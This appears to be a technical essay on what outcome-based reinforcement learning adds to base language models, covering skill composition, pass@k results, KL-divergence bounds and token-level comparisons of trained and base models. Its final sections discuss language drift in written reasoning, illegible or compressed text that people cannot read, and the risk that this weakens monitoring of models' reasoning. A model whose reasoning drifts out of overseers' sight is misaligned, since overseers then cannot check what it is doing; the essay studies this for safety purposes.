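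Training can teach a model to combine several steps into one. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used RL that rewarded only correct final answers. The model first got better at applying individual rules. Later it began to merge several rules into a single valid step, and it reused these merged steps on new problems. Eventually it solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. By contrast, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers produced many invalid shortcuts.

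Merging several steps into one can make a distant solution much easier to reach. With 10 possible moves at each step, there are 10 billion sequences of ten moves. If a model has learned two useful five-move routines and can treat each as one move, it has 12 options at each step. A solution that consists of one routine followed by the other is then among only 144 two-move sequences. Repeated merging could turn human skills into methods that no mathematician would recognise as a combination of familiar ones. These methods would technically still be recombinations of human skills, but that would be little reassurance about how humanlike the model's thinking was.

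A more direct objection is that the sheer number of combinations also makes useful ones hard to find. Testing all 8.3 trillion five-skill combinations at one per second would take more than 260,000 years, and most would be worthless. *Skill-Mix* avoids this difficulty by telling the model which skills to combine. A researcher has to decide which combinations to try and needs some way to recognise success, so optimising for outcomes still seems necessary.

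RL doesn't guarantee a good search either, since it can reinforce only the combinations that the model already tries. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that RL mostly made models better at carrying out plans they already knew, while poor planning still stopped them on unfamiliar problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The model could then combine skills it had learned separately, but it almost always failed when a task needed a qualitatively different solution. The mathematical results suggest that larger models can search better, although they can't show how much of the improvement comes from RL.

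Results can also determine which ideas the search keeps, without any further training of the model. Liam Price, who didn't finish college and says he can't verify the proofs himself, asks a chatbot to solve an Erdős problem, has a fresh copy check its answer, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. With Barreto he used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and a second AI tool certified that the proof's logic was sound. The agents on Epoch AI's benchmark can work for up to 72 hours and test their attempts in Lean as they go.

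Models also don't seem to find proofs by trying trillions of combinations. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had made ten mathematical advances. According to the announcement, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000, or $200 each. This figure may leave out failed attempts on other problems, and Astra failed on nearly all of the 68 Erdős problems it tried with a budget of $300 each. Even so, a model that can find such a proof for $200 must have a good sense of where to look. Pretraining on mathematicians' work could have supplied much of that sense and RL could have improved it, but these results don't show how much each contributed, because the models had been through both.

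Premise 2 is therefore plausible as a claim about search, since something has to pick out the rare useful combinations. But a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or a patient user can do that without changing the model's policy. Premise 2 supports premise 3 only if training for results supplies the ability itself, and the experiments on small models are only partial evidence that it does. RL taught those models to combine skills they already had, sometimes only after they had seen examples of skills being combined.

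## What outcome-based training adds to a base model

Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's score by sharpening the model, so that it reliably produces good answers it already produced occasionally. It can also create new competence, so that the model solves problems it would never have solved before, however often it tried. The experiments on composing skills show signs of both. If RL mostly sharpens, then the capability attributed to it in premise 2 came mostly from pretraining, and developers can expect less from optimising for outcomes than the argument assumes.

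### Counting attempts

A single attempt at each problem can't reliably distinguish a base model that solves it once in a thousand tries from one that can never solve it, because both will usually fail. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. With a probability of 0.001 per attempt, a model has a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts.

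Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ of the attempts, picked at random, would include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 256 attempts are right, the estimate for pass@10 is 7.7 per cent.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves eight of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 72 per cent, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100 to 80 per cent.

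### The best policy under a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, the best policy $q^\star$ multiplies the base model's probability for each response, $\pi_0(y)$, by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divides by the total, $Z$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows why no other policy does better. For any policy $q$, the expected reward minus the penalty equals

$$J(q)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\parallel q^\star)$$

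The first term is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is zero if $q=q^\star$ and positive otherwise, so $q^\star$ is the only optimal policy.

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, this policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. To reach a success rate of 90 per cent, a developer needs a $\beta$ of about 0.45 if the base model succeeds half the time, 0.23 if it succeeds once in ten attempts, and 0.11 if it succeeds once in a thousand. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the base model with every wrong response removed. Someone with enough time could get the same responses by sampling from the base model and discarding the failures.

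The formula only reweights responses the base model could already produce, but this limit is weaker than it sounds because the softmax gives every text some probability. With $\beta=0.01$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about $10^{43}$, which would make the model almost certain to produce a solution that its base would write once in $10^{30}$ attempts. But the formula describes the best policy over all possible responses, while in real training the model learns only from the responses it samples.

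### The least distance that success requires

The KL divergence also puts a minimum price on capability. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the trained model always solves it. The trained model $q$ then gives probability only to correct responses. The base model's probability for each of those is $p$ times the filtered model's, which we can write as $\pi_c(y)$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\parallel\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\parallel\pi_c)-\ln p\;\ge\;-\ln p$$

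No model can become certain to solve a problem without moving at least $-\ln p$ nats from its base model on that problem. The filtered model moves exactly that far. A lower success rate costs less:

| Base model's success rate | Least KL for 50% success | For 90% | For certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.14 nats | 0.95 nats | 1.4 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 nats | 5.9 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 nats | 12.1 nats | 13.8 nats |
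| 1 in $10^{30}$ | 34 nats | 62 nats | 69 nats |

This gives premise 3 an exact form for a single task. The less often the base model succeeded, the further the policy must move to succeed reliably. But the result gives only the minimum distance on that task, and doesn't determine how the trained model would respond to a request for relationship advice or whether it would lie to its developer. On the task itself, the reliable policy that moves the least keeps the base model's relative probabilities among correct solutions, so it will usually solve the problem in a familiar way. Actual training may move the policy much further than this minimum.

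The distances are also small per token in long responses, since 69 nats over a 10,000-token solution is about 0.007 nats per token. The base model's success rate $p$ depends on the prompt. A hint that raised it from one in $10^{30}$ to one in a thousand would reduce the distance by 62 nats without any training.

A user can also increase the chance of success by drawing $n$ responses from the base model and keeping the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-$n$ sampling. Suppose a response outscores a fraction $F$ of the base model's responses. It wins if the other $n-1$ responses all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $nF^{n-1}$. The average of $\ln F$ among winning responses is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence from the base model is

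$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This figure is exact if no two responses have the same score, and an upper bound if some do. It is 5.9 nats for 1,000 attempts and 12.8 for a million. Right-or-wrong scoring produces many ties, so the true distance can be much smaller. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, choosing from 1,000 responses moves it only 3.7 nats and gives a 63 per cent chance of success. Finding a one-in-$10^{30}$ solution this way would take around $10^{30}$ attempts, so selection alone is practical for moving the model a few nats but not 69.

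### Base models that catch up

Much of the current dispute goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025), which compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Both versions got the same prompts and, on the hardest problems, up to 1,024 attempts. The trained models did much better on the first attempt, but the base models generally caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

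To see how this changed during training, the team used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
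| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end, the model solved about 43 fewer test problems than its base model did when each was given 256 attempts per problem. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, so the later training seems mostly to have taught the model those particular training problems. Even the sharpening was incomplete, since the final model solved 28 per cent of the test problems at the first attempt, while its base model could solve 69 per cent in 256 attempts. Five other RL algorithms left similar gaps.

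The two models also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model did not, but failed four that the starting model solved. The base model gave high probability to the trained model's mathematical solutions, although this test covered only two problems with 16 responses to each.

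By contrast, fine-tuning on another model's reasoning did expand what a model could solve. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. This is some evidence against premise 2, because imitation added competence where RL did not. But DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a long RL run, so training on outcomes may have indirectly supplied part of that competence.

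### What pass@k can miss

An attempt counts as a success if its final answer is right, so a model given enough attempts can succeed by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and random guessing would solve 64 per cent of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that a model had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. The pattern also held for programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result, though the hand-checked samples were small.

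A right answer doesn't show that the model used the reasoning it wrote, either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting a model's written reasoning short at successive points and measuring how much its answer changed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with RL on 40 puzzle tasks. On 19 of them, the answer depended less on the written reasoning after training than before. On tasks where the reasoning after training was unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, training a model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy. RL had taught the model something useful on those tasks without teaching it to reason in writing. Giving the model a few good worked examples before RL largely fixed this.

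Pass@k can also miss solutions that the base model produces too rarely to appear in the attempts allowed. And even when a base model matches the trained model over many attempts, it is less useful, because someone still has to pick the one right answer from hundreds of wrong ones. That is easy with a reliable checker but may be impossible for a business plan.

Most of these results also come from small models and short training runs. Yue and colleagues trained for at most 450 steps in the experiment above, and they left open whether much more RL would take a model past the abilities of its base model. Their results are good evidence about common RL recipes for small open models in 2025, but weak evidence about the largest training runs of 2026.

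### Getting similar gains without rewards

If RL only brings out abilities a base model already has, some other method should be able to do the same without rewards. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study this possibility using a strict definition of sharpening, in which a model improves by favouring the responses it scores highest itself, such as those it gives the highest probability. Sharpening in this sense uses no outside feedback, so it can't add information.

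Outcome-based training can help because judging a finished response is often easier than finding a good one. A model can quickly calculate the probability of a given response, but no known algorithm can efficiently find its most probable response in the worst case. In one experiment, researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. For many combinations of models and tasks, this was more accurate than choosing the most probable token at every step.

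RL with a checker doesn't have the same limit. If a model assigns two answers equal probability, the checker can add new information by marking which one is right. RL could therefore go beyond sharpening in Huang and colleagues' sense, but whether it does is an empirical question.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) offers the most direct evidence that outcome-based training often adds no new abilities to a base model. Its method, power sampling, raises the base model's probability for each whole response to a power, such as 2 or 4, and samples from the result. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model begins 40 per cent of its solutions with step A, which allows only one ending, and 60 per cent with step B, which splits evenly among three endings. Each complete solution that begins with B then has a probability of 20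 per cent. Squaring the probabilities of the first steps favours B by 0.36 to 0.16, but squaring the probabilities of whole solutions favours A by 0.16 to 0.12. Power sampling therefore favours steps that lead to one very likely solution over steps that lead to many unlikely ones.

Nobody can list every possible response, so the sampler approximates. It picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions. Karan and Du report that this method nearly matched RL on a mathematics benchmark and beat it on programming and general requests, without training or a checker. The base model's responses also stayed diverse, so pass@k didn't drop.

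If a method that never sees a reward gains as much as RL, then the model learned little from the rewards about those tasks that its probabilities didn't already contain. The comparison is fairest in mathematics, because the RL models had been trained on mathematics and not on the tasks where power sampling beat them. However, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found that power sampling did not recover RL's gains on harder competition problems, and Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, say the original sampler takes a lot of compute and is slow to settle. A faster version, *Power-SMC* (2026), matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one sampler.

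### How RL loses rare solutions

Under the ideal formula, RL should make every correct response more common, so something else must explain why trained models lose solutions. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to problems that the base model solves between about 0.2 and 10 per cent of the time. If it solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and each round of RL draws eight responses, 92 per cent of rounds will contain no correct response. The model learns nothing about the problem from those rounds. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights, which may make the rare solution even rarer before RL can reinforce it.

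Zhou tested this explanation by first drawing eight responses to each problem from the base model. Training used rewards as usual on problems where at least one response was right, and kept the policy close to the base model on the rest. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, this did better than ordinary RL with both one attempt and many. Yue and colleagues had less success applying a small KL penalty to every problem, which left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from particular training methods and is not a necessary result of raising accuracy.

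Dymetman describes another possible cause, that a network may be unable to represent the filtered model. In a toy example, nine of the 27 possible three-token sequences are correct because their first and last tokens match. The trained model chose each token based only on the previous one, so the last token couldn't depend directly on the first. With $\beta=0.1$, it learned to put 97 per cent of its probability on one particular token repeated three times. It was almost always right, but it rarely produced any of the other eight correct sequences. A language model can use much more of the preceding text, but giving the same correct answer every time may still be easier for it to learn than keeping many correct answers in their old proportions.

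### Problems the model never solves

New competence would be easiest to see on problems where the base model always fails, but the model learns least from these problems in ordinary RL, because a group of wrong responses contains nothing to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would need, on average, 125,000 groups of eight to produce its first success. Yue and colleagues think the human prior adds to the difficulty. It makes some success possible in a vast space of texts, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to solutions that are already likely under the prior.

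*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that longer training works if developers control it carefully. Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since pass@256 kept falling as training continued in Yue and colleagues' run.

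Cai and colleagues tried to close the gap with a curriculum. They gave five small models up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how soon a correct answer appeared. For each model, they then picked ten problems it solved only with difficulty and ten just beyond its reach. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to these 20, and they briefly trained the small model to imitate them before starting RL on a larger set of suitably difficult problems. They ran this cycle three times, testing the model's limits again at the start of each round.

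Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The five base models had a total of 538 failed problems, and their curriculum-trained versions solved 226 of these. Total failures fell by only 188, to 350, so the trained models must also have failed on 38 problems that their base versions could solve.

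These figures need some caution. For one model, the paper counts 86 problems unsolved at the start, but its reported pass@256 scores imply only 53. Some base scores are also surprisingly low. One model already trained in reasoning solved just 17 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. Part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer in the format the test required. The successful method also combined RL with imitation of a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had found that imitation alone could expand the range of problems a model can solve. The experiment shows that training that includes RL can enable a model to solve problems its base model did not, but it doesn't show that rewards alone can do this.

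A curriculum can also let RL reach solutions that no feasible amount of sampling from the base model would reveal. Suppose a solution is one in $10^{30}$ for the base model, too rare to train on directly. If the difficulty divides into ten stages, and each stage becomes a one-in-a-thousand event once the model has mastered the stage before, RL can cover the distance of 69 nats in ten steps of 6.9. Far-superhuman capability could therefore come from RL even if each round only sharpened the model, making it better at something it could already do occasionally, provided that someone or something kept supplying problems of the right difficulty.

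## Measuring how far trained models move from their base models

The minimum of $-\ln p$ nats, where $p$ is the base model's success rate, doesn't show how far training actually moves a model. Researchers have therefore begun to compare trained models with their base models directly, and they do it in several ways:

| Measure | What researchers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence per token | The two models' probabilities for the next token, after the same text | How small differences add up over a long response |
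| Divergence of whole responses | The probabilities the two models give to complete responses | Which differences matter, since wording counts as much as substance |
| Changed weights | The numbers inside the two networks | What the changes do to behaviour |
| Token swapping | Accuracy before and after one model supplies some of the other's tokens | Anything that does not affect the score |
| Legibility | How well an outside reader can follow the reasoning | Changes of motive that leave the text readable |

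### Most next-token predictions barely change

*Sparse but Critical*, a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions of it trained by outcome-based RL. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and gives the policy extra room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. The other was trained with SimpleRL, which limits the policy more tightly. The team had the trained models answer the AIME 2024 competition problems, then compared the probabilities that the trained model and the base model gave to the next token at every position in the responses.

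The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence. It averages the two distributions to get a midpoint $M$, then averages the KL divergence of each from that midpoint:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \parallel M)$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It is 0.24 for the model whose rate of answering 77 rose from 25% to 90%.

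The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions under DAPO and more than 98 per cent under SimpleRL. DAPO also improved accuracy more, raising it from about 8 to 45 per cent, while SimpleRL raised it to about 26 per cent. Premise 3 predicts this pattern, but two recipes are very little evidence for it.

This measurement misses some changes. The team compared only the most probable tokens, which together made up 70 per cent of the probability, because the models sampled only from these. If a token's probability rose from 75 to 99 per cent, the position would count as unchanged. But the changes remained sparse when the team estimated the full distributions, so the cut-off doesn't explain the result.

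Divergence was highest at the start of a response, where a model commits to an approach, and rose slightly again at the end, where it formats the answer and stops. The positions that hardly changed mostly held numerals, operators and other parts of formulas. In a smaller model trained with DAPO, divergence rose throughout training, and the largest divergences grew fastest.

Even where the two models clearly differed, the RL-trained model mostly chose words that the base model already ranked highly. The DAPO model's first choice was among the base model's top three at over 80 per cent of these positions, and the SimpleRL model's at over 90 per cent. The base model gave a probability below 0.01 to only about 5 per cent of DAPO's first choices and almost none of SimpleRL's. The team notes that these unlikely choices may still matter for reasoning, since DAPO, the stronger model, made more of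 them.

### Borrowing the trained model's words

Counting changed positions can't show whether they produce the gain in accuracy. To test this, the Qwen team had the base model write responses but let the RL model choose the next token wherever the two models diverged by more than a set amount. The team also did the reverse, inserting the base model's choices into the RL model's responses.

| Who writes most of the response | Who supplies the swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
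|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | From 8% to over 25% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | From 8% to over 44% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 29 (5%) | From 26% to about 8% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | From 45% to about 8% |

Replacing fewer than 40 of the base model's tokens with the SimpleRL model's choices made the base model about as accurate as the SimpleRL model. Replacing a similar number of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's choices eliminated the gain. These latter substitutes mostly looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have treated the two words as interchangeable.

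In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that trained the chess models, used a simpler rule. When the base model and the RL model had the same first choice for the next token, the base model sampled as usual. When their first choices differed, they used the RL model's choice. They tested this on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 10.0 per cent at the first attempt, and the RL model solved 19.3 per cent. The combination solved 18.4 per cent while taking only about 4 per cent of its tokens from the RL model, so it recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain (95 per cent interval, 77.0 to 108.6). On an easier set of problems, the same rule recovered between 87 and 107 per cent of the gain for three pairs of models.

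The combined responses all began with the same borrowed word, "Alright". When the team made the base model begin with this word, with no further help, its accuracy rose to 13.2 per cent, an increase equal to 35 per cent of the whole gain. The exact figure is uncertain because forcing "Alright, I", which is how the RL model begins, gave only 11.6 per cent, and the base model's accuracy without any forced words varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 per cent from run to run.

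A model can't learn mathematics from an opening word, so the word presumably makes the model more likely to continue with careful working, as the textbook page did in the primes example.

The later borrowed words added another 5.2 percentage points, and simple rules could not reproduce their effect. In a sample of successful responses, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Only 2.6 per cent were openings, "Wait" or similar signs of reflection. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed cues, such as a heading straight after a formula, its accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent. They suggest that RL may have made the model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. The base model's uncertainty predicted well where the two models would diverge, but not which word the RL model would produce.

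Each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model then continues, so an RL-trained model may differ from its base model by more than the few better decisions these results suggest. The combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, close to the RL model's average of about 6,500 and roughly double the base model's.

### How small changes add up to a great distance

The KL divergence between two models' whole responses is the sum of their divergences at each position, averaged over the texts that the first model writes:

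$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \parallel Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t}))\big]$$

$P$ is the trained model, $Q$ is the base model, and $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Suppose, for illustration, that the average divergence is 0.01 nats per token. The RL model's responses are about 6,500 tokens long, so the total divergence would be about 65 nats. A typical response would then be about $10^{28}$ times less probable under the base model than under the trained one.

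Those 65 nats can still come from a small share of positions. If 96 per cent of positions don't change, the other 260 need to diverge by only 0.25 nats each. Raising a word's probability from 50 to 84 per cent produces a divergence of 0.25 nats.

A trained model can move 65 nats from its base model without learning anything difficult. If the base model already solved a problem once in ten attempts, making success certain would take only 2.3 nats. The other 63 or so would come from differences in wording, length and layout that the right answer didn't require.

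Lowering the sampling temperature can move a model much further, even without training. At a temperature near zero, a base model always picks its most probable token. If that token has a probability of 90 per cent at every position, each choice adds $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105 nats, so over a response of 6,500 tokens the model moves about 685 nats from the same model at a temperature of 1. Yet we would not expect a lower temperature to give a model inhuman motives.

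Divergence can also understate a change, because a choice adds to the total only at the point where the model makes it, however much of the later text depends on it. Suppose a base model begins 1 per cent of its responses with "Alright" and training makes it always do so. The first position adds 4.6 nats. If training changes nothing else, the later positions add nothing, even though almost every sentence may differ from what the base model usually writes.

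Premise 3 can therefore be true of whole responses and nearly false of individual predictions, even for the same model on the same day.

### More movement without more capability

Different training methods can also move a model by very different amounts for the same gain. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter base model in two ways on the same mathematics problems. RL rewarded correct final answers. Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, either with or without that model's long "thinking" text. The table compares the base model with the RL version and the version fine-tuned on solutions without thinking.

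| | Base model | After RL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 32.3% |
| Score in following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| KL from the base model, mathematics | 0 | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL from the base model, following instructions | 0 | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average shift in a token's rank | 0 | 0.98 | 10.6 |

The RL version improved far more in mathematics but moved less than a quarter as far from the base model. It moved even less on instruction-following, which the training didn't cover. *Sparse but Critical* also found that fine-tuning on demonstrations changed many more positions than RL did.

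One of the test prompts was a request for a resignation email. In the RL model's answer, only 14 tokens had a different rank in the base model. A fine-tuned model's answer had 158 such tokens, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", because training on mathematics had taught it to handle the email the way it would handle a hard math problem.

Huan and colleagues also reduced the activity in each layer of the networks to its two main directions of variation and measured how far training moved the average. On mathematics, the shift was 8.5 for the RL version and about 20 for both fine-tuned versions. But similar internal shifts can evidently accompany quite different effects on behaviour. On everyday tasks, the RL version shifted almost as far as the version fine-tuned with thinking text, 36.9 against 38.2, even though it performed much better.

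Changes to the weights are even harder to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) reports that RL can concentrate its effective updates in a relatively small part of the network. But even 1 per cent of a 14-billion-parameter model is 140 million parameters. Huan and colleagues point out that large weight changes may leave a model's outputs unchanged, while subtle ones can substantially shift its internal activity.

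Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the possible solutions to a new task, RL tends to find those with little KL divergence from the base model, and so it forgets less of what the model could already do. This makes sense because RL reinforces responses that the model produced, which must already have been fairly probable, whereas demonstrations can pull a model towards text it would hardly ever have written. Huan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the fine-tuned version lost 28 percentage points in following instructions and the RL version lost none.

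In that experiment, the method that added more capability moved the policy less. Premise 3 may still hold within a single RL run, where accuracy and divergence tend to rise together, but it fails as a comparison between methods. Distance from the base model may also be a poor measure of distance from human behaviour. The demonstrations came from another language model. If skilled people had written them, fine-tuning might have moved the model further from its base model and closer to human behaviour.

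### Why outcome rewards leave the reasoning text unconstrained

Safety researchers worry about one kind of movement in particular, because they read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. Sullivan and Koller use the term "language drift" for a departure of this text, together with the answer, from human language. They define it as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

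where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write in response to the prompt $x$.

According to the paper's first theorem, outcome-based RL puts no upper limit on drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, then gives the right answer. As this model's share in a mixture with the starting model increases, the expected reward never falls, because the hypothetical model always gets the maximum reward, but the divergence from human language grows without limit.

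Fine-tuning on demonstrations can move a model only a limited distance from its base model. After each stage of training, the model has to predict the demonstrations at least as well as it did before, so the probability it assigns them can't shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from a distribution that gives every possible text a nonzero probability, and the limit may be very large.

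These theorems describe what each kind of training permits. The mixture in the first proof is a mathematical construction, and nothing suggests that real training would follow that path. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a given fine-tuning run may drift more than an RL run on the same task.

They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that developers can't fully prevent drift without giving up performance, and that this may make models' reasoning harder to monitor. The proof supports a weaker conclusion. As the primes example showed, a model that never makes human mistakes is infinitely far from people by this measure. In that example a quarter of people answer correctly, so the answer alone adds this much drift:

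| Model's success rate | Drift in the answer |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 nats |
| 99% | 2.9 nats |
| 99.9% | 4.6 nats |
| 99.9999% | 9.8 nats |

None of this requires the working to become harder to read. Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and argue that, on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to write mistaken working and then give a correct answer, so the working would no longer mean what it used to. But the model could instead write correct working in ordinary language, as a good mathematician does. That would count as drift because few people write such working, even though many could read it. Sullivan and Koller also admit that the theorem doesn't show how much drift a useful level of accuracy needs.

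### The drift that appeared in small models

Sullivan and Koller suspected that a model drifts when it has to discover new behaviour, but not when it only has to make existing behaviour more reliable. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, each five times with RL and five times by fine-tuning on worked solutions.

Nobody can calculate the probability of a text under all human language, so the researchers measured legibility instead. They showed three other small models the first part of a solution, without the question, and had them guess its final answer. They repeated this with longer parts, up to nine tenths of the solution. A model that can follow the working should need less of it to guess correctly. In the last column, a negative score means the RL model's solutions were harder to follow than those of a fine-tuned model with similar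 accuracy.

| Base model | Accuracy before training | After RL | After fine-tuning | Relative legibility after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Qwen had less to learn than its initial score suggests, because in another 41 per cent of cases it gave the right answer but then went on to invent and answer new questions. Much of its improvement therefore came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems at all, and only their solutions became harder to follow.

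This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak. Qwen was also much better at mathematics than the other two, which could instead explain the difference. The test also penalises solutions that reach their conclusion late, even if every sentence is clear.

Models from separate RL runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's solutions than models from separate fine-tuning runs were. Sullivan and Koller infer that each RL run moved its model in a different direction. If that holds for larger models, a developer could not rely on a second model trained on the same tasks to monitor the first.

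Despite the drift, the solutions are still in English that a patient teacher could mark, though it is clumsy and sometimes muddles a term. When asked for the price of grooming a dog, the RL-trained Llama wrote about the cost of the dog before reaching the correct answer of $70. To find how many jewels someone has if they have two fewer than 25, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Other solutions restated the question at tedious length.

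The models relied on the text of the solutions. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a solution with one written for a different question, the probability of the original answer fell substantially.

### Shorthand or inhuman thought

Larger models have produced stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning in which the line "Ear illusions" and several stray quotation marks appear between remarks about writing code. They also cite Jose (2025), who found that reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages and are considerably less accurate when these passages are removed.

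Jose's result shows that the passages do something useful, but not what that is. They might abbreviate ordinary reasoning, as a doctor's notes do, or they might express steps that no person would take. Translating them could help to tell which. Some users complain that Anthropic's Claude models write sentences like "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Nothing inhuman is left after the jargon is translated. Nobody has published a comparable translation of the GPT-5 fragment.

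Some evidence suggests that shorthand comes easily to language models. Zhu and colleagues (2026), whose work Sullivan and Koller also summarise, prompted models to compress text into a form that models can read but people can't, with little loss of information. This took no further training, so unreadable text doesn't by itself show that RL has given a model a new way of thinking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is even weaker evidence of that, because bilingual people also mix languages.

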